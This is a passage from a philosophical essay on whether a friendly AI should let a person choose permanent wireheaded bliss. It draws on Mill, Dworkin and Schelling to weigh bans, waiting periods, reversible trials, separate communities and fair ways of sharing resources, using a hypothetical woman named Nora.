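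The philosopher Gerald Dworkin would allow more interference than Mill. In *Paternalism*, he defends some limits on choices that are dangerous and irreversible, especially if they would damage a person's ability to choose freely later. *Vice, Crime, and American Law* summarises his example of Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, because he knew the Sirens' song would enchant him. People rarely agree to a particular restriction in advance, but Dworkin suggests they might agree to give a government limited powers to impose such restrictions, as insurance against their own irrational or uninformed decisions. Many people who are unsure about bliss would probably want this insurance, but convinced hedonists would not, and the restrictions would still apply to them.

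Permanent bliss also affects other people. Mill thought it was not tyranny to make a man support his children. An AI could feed and house a wirehead's child, but the child would still lose a parent. Friends have a weaker claim, since most of us accept that a friend may move abroad or enter a monastery and never write.

Alexey Turchin, who writes about global risks, worries about the effects of many people choosing to wirehead themselves. He and a coauthor argue that people who can stimulate their brains without limit may stop working, having children and looking after their health. Societies have coped with earlier addictions because the harm spread slowly or affected a small group. A new method would be more dangerous if anyone could set it up from free instructions, it seemed harmless at first, and users wanted to raise the dose and share it with friends.

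Turchin thinks wireheading technology could contribute to the collapse of a civilisation but is very unlikely to cause extinction by itself. Most people don't try heroin even though they could get it, and over many generations, natural selection would favour those who resist stimulation. He also thinks people's liking for a varied life offers some protection, because someone who wants many pleasures is less likely to settle for just one.

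The effect on population depends on how many people choose bliss and how many children everyone else has. Suppose a tenth of each generation becomes wireheads and has no children. If the remaining couples have 2.2 children on average, each generation is 1% smaller than the last, since 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. If they have 2.3, each generation is 3.5% larger. A friendly AI could do the work that wireheads gave up. The more serious danger would then be that too few people were paying attention to notice if the AI went wrong.

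### Four rules for one request

Suppose Nora, a healthy 45-year-old with close friends and a twelve-year-old son, asks a friendly AI for permanent uniform bliss. She is not depressed, has thought about it for years, and understands what she would give up.

If the AI bans wireheading, Nora's son keeps his mother. But the ban would still apply when she was ninety and her son had grown up, so it needs a justification besides his interests. One possible justification is that bliss is bad for her, but that assumes a theory of wellbeing she rejects. Another is that the ban protects people with less self-control, but then the AI denies her the choice because of other people's weakness.

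People who fear their own weakness could instead ask for a personal ban. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people try to control their later behavior, for example by putting the alarm clock across the room. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) imagined a register of people who had chosen never to be served alcohol again, with penalties for anyone who served them. An AI could keep a similar register for bliss, and Nora would not sign it. Schelling warned that people who signed might later have a good reason to change their minds, such as a terminal illness, and that employers or spouses might pressure others to sign.

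A rule that **permits wireheading after informing people and making them wait** would probably let Nora go ahead. Mill would have let people buy poison if the seller labelled it and recorded the sale, perhaps with a witness present. Schelling notes that a compulsory delay can stop an impulse only if the impulse fades before the delay ends. He also considers making people confirm a contract three times.

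When someone's wishes keep changing, asking them to confirm a choice several times works less well than it seems to. Suppose the AI asks each person on three randomly chosen days a year whether they want permanent bliss, and grants it if they say yes all three times.

| Share of days on which the person wants bliss | Chance of three yeses in one year | Chance of permanent bliss within ten years |
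|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 74% |
| 90% | 73% | Over 99% |

Someone who is evenly torn and is asked every year will probably end up in permanent bliss, because a single yes is final. Asking ten times a year, and requiring a yes each time, would reduce this person's chance over ten years to about 1%, while nearly everyone who wanted bliss nine days in ten would still get it. But asking Nora more often would not help her if her wish were steady and mistaken.

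She would also depend on the AI for her information. The AI would benefit if she chose bliss, provided that bliss takes fewer resources than a varied life and the AI can use the difference for its other goals. Mill saw considerable force in the argument that a state may shield people from those who profit by tempting them.

**Reversible trials** would let Nora find out what bliss is like. The AI could give her a month of it, return her to her earlier state of mind, and then ask what she wants. But when the month ended, she would probably want to stay, and the AI would have to bring her back anyway.

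Schelling discusses a similar case from a film of *Moby Dick*, in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab begs them to stop but bears no grudge afterwards. Schelling at first thought the sailors were obviously right, then began to doubt that Ahab's later gratitude proved it, since the man who is grateful is no longer in pain. He concluded that he was siding with the Ahab who wanted to live, though he could not weigh that life against the pain. If Nora thanked the AI for bringing her back, her thanks would prove just as little, because she might also have thanked it for leaving her in bliss.

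The trial therefore needs an agreement that Nora can't cancel halfway through. Schelling pointed out that American law did not enforce such agreements. Someone could enter a weight-loss camp, but could not legally bind the managers to keep him there once he asked to leave.

Returning her to her earlier state of mind is also difficult. If the AI restores her mind exactly, she will lose what she learned and make the same choice again for the same reasons. If it lets her keep her memories, she may still crave the bliss.

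The AI could avoid a final decision by offering bliss for a year at a time. Mill mentions Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited period. If Nora came out for one day each year to decide again, she would still spend 99.7% of her time in bliss, and she could leave if she had been wrong. This seems the least risky form of permission, but it is not what she asked for. She might dread that day, find that another friend had died, and ask why the AI kept waking her. If the AI never let her waive the yearly decision, it would in effect ban permanent bliss.

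**Separate communities** could adopt different rules, and Nora could move to one that allowed permanent bliss. *Book Review* describes Bostrom's suggestion of zones where the AI gives no help at all. A climber who wants real danger could go there and would die if she fell. Scott Alexander extends the idea to an archipelago of zones with different amounts of comfort and difficulty, where people might enjoy moving between bliss and hardship more than staying in either.

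But he asks what should happen if the climber falls into a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice. Giving everyone in the zone a safe word that calls for rescue would make the danger less real. Allowing zones without a safe word raises much the same question as allowing permanent bliss, except that Nora would never call for help.

Communities also can't decide everything separately. Nora's son did not choose the community she wants to join, and children born there would grow up among people who consider bliss the normal end of a life. Someone has to decide how old children must be to choose bliss and whether they may leave. A community can't settle this alone if its members might want to keep the children there, so the AI would need at least some rules that applied everywhere.

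### What is a fair share?

Even if Nora gets her wish, the AI has to decide what share of resources to give her. The reader of *In Praise of Boredom* who contrasted *Mario Kart* players like himself with people who always need new games suggested giving each group half. Those who needed new games could use up their half at an increasing rate, while the *Mario Kart* players enjoyed themselves for longer.

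Suppose the AI has 10,100 units of resources to divide between Nora and Omar, who wants a varied life. A year of bliss uses 1 unit, and a year of varied life uses 100. Both can live as long as their resources last.

| Rule | Nora's share | Nora's years | Omar's share | Omar's years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources | 5,050 | 5,050 | 5,050 | 50.5 |
| Equal lifespans | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
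| Most happy years in total | 10,100 | 10,100 | 0 | 0 |

The last rule kills Omar because he uses more resources, so it protects variety only for people who need few resources to enjoy it. Equal lifespans reward people whose tastes use more resources, though they seem kinder. If Omar decided he also needed a private moon, Nora would have to die sooner so that he could have it. Under equal resources, the moon would come out of Omar's own share, and the AI would not have to judge whose kind of happiness was better. But Omar could fairly complain that he never chose to need variety and will die 5,000 years before Nora because of it.

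His complaint is more serious if his life needs to keep getting more complex. If the resources he uses each year grow by 2% annually, his 5,050 units last about 35 years instead of 50.5. With a hundred times as many units, he could live 5,050 years if his needs stayed constant, but only about 234 if they grew at that rate. In a rich universe, then, the growth in his needs matters much more than how much he needs at first.

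Giving everyone an equal share also requires deciding who counts. Someone who favoured bliss could create a hundred blissful minds with the resources one varied life uses in a year, and each could claim as large a share as Omar. The AI could prevent this by dividing resources among the people already alive and requiring anyone who creates a new mind to support it from their own share.

Equal resources have a further advantage if Nora can leave bliss. After 1,000 years of bliss, she would still have 4,050 units, enough for about 40 years of varied life. Under equal lifespans, she would also be free to leave, but her whole share would support only one year of varied life.
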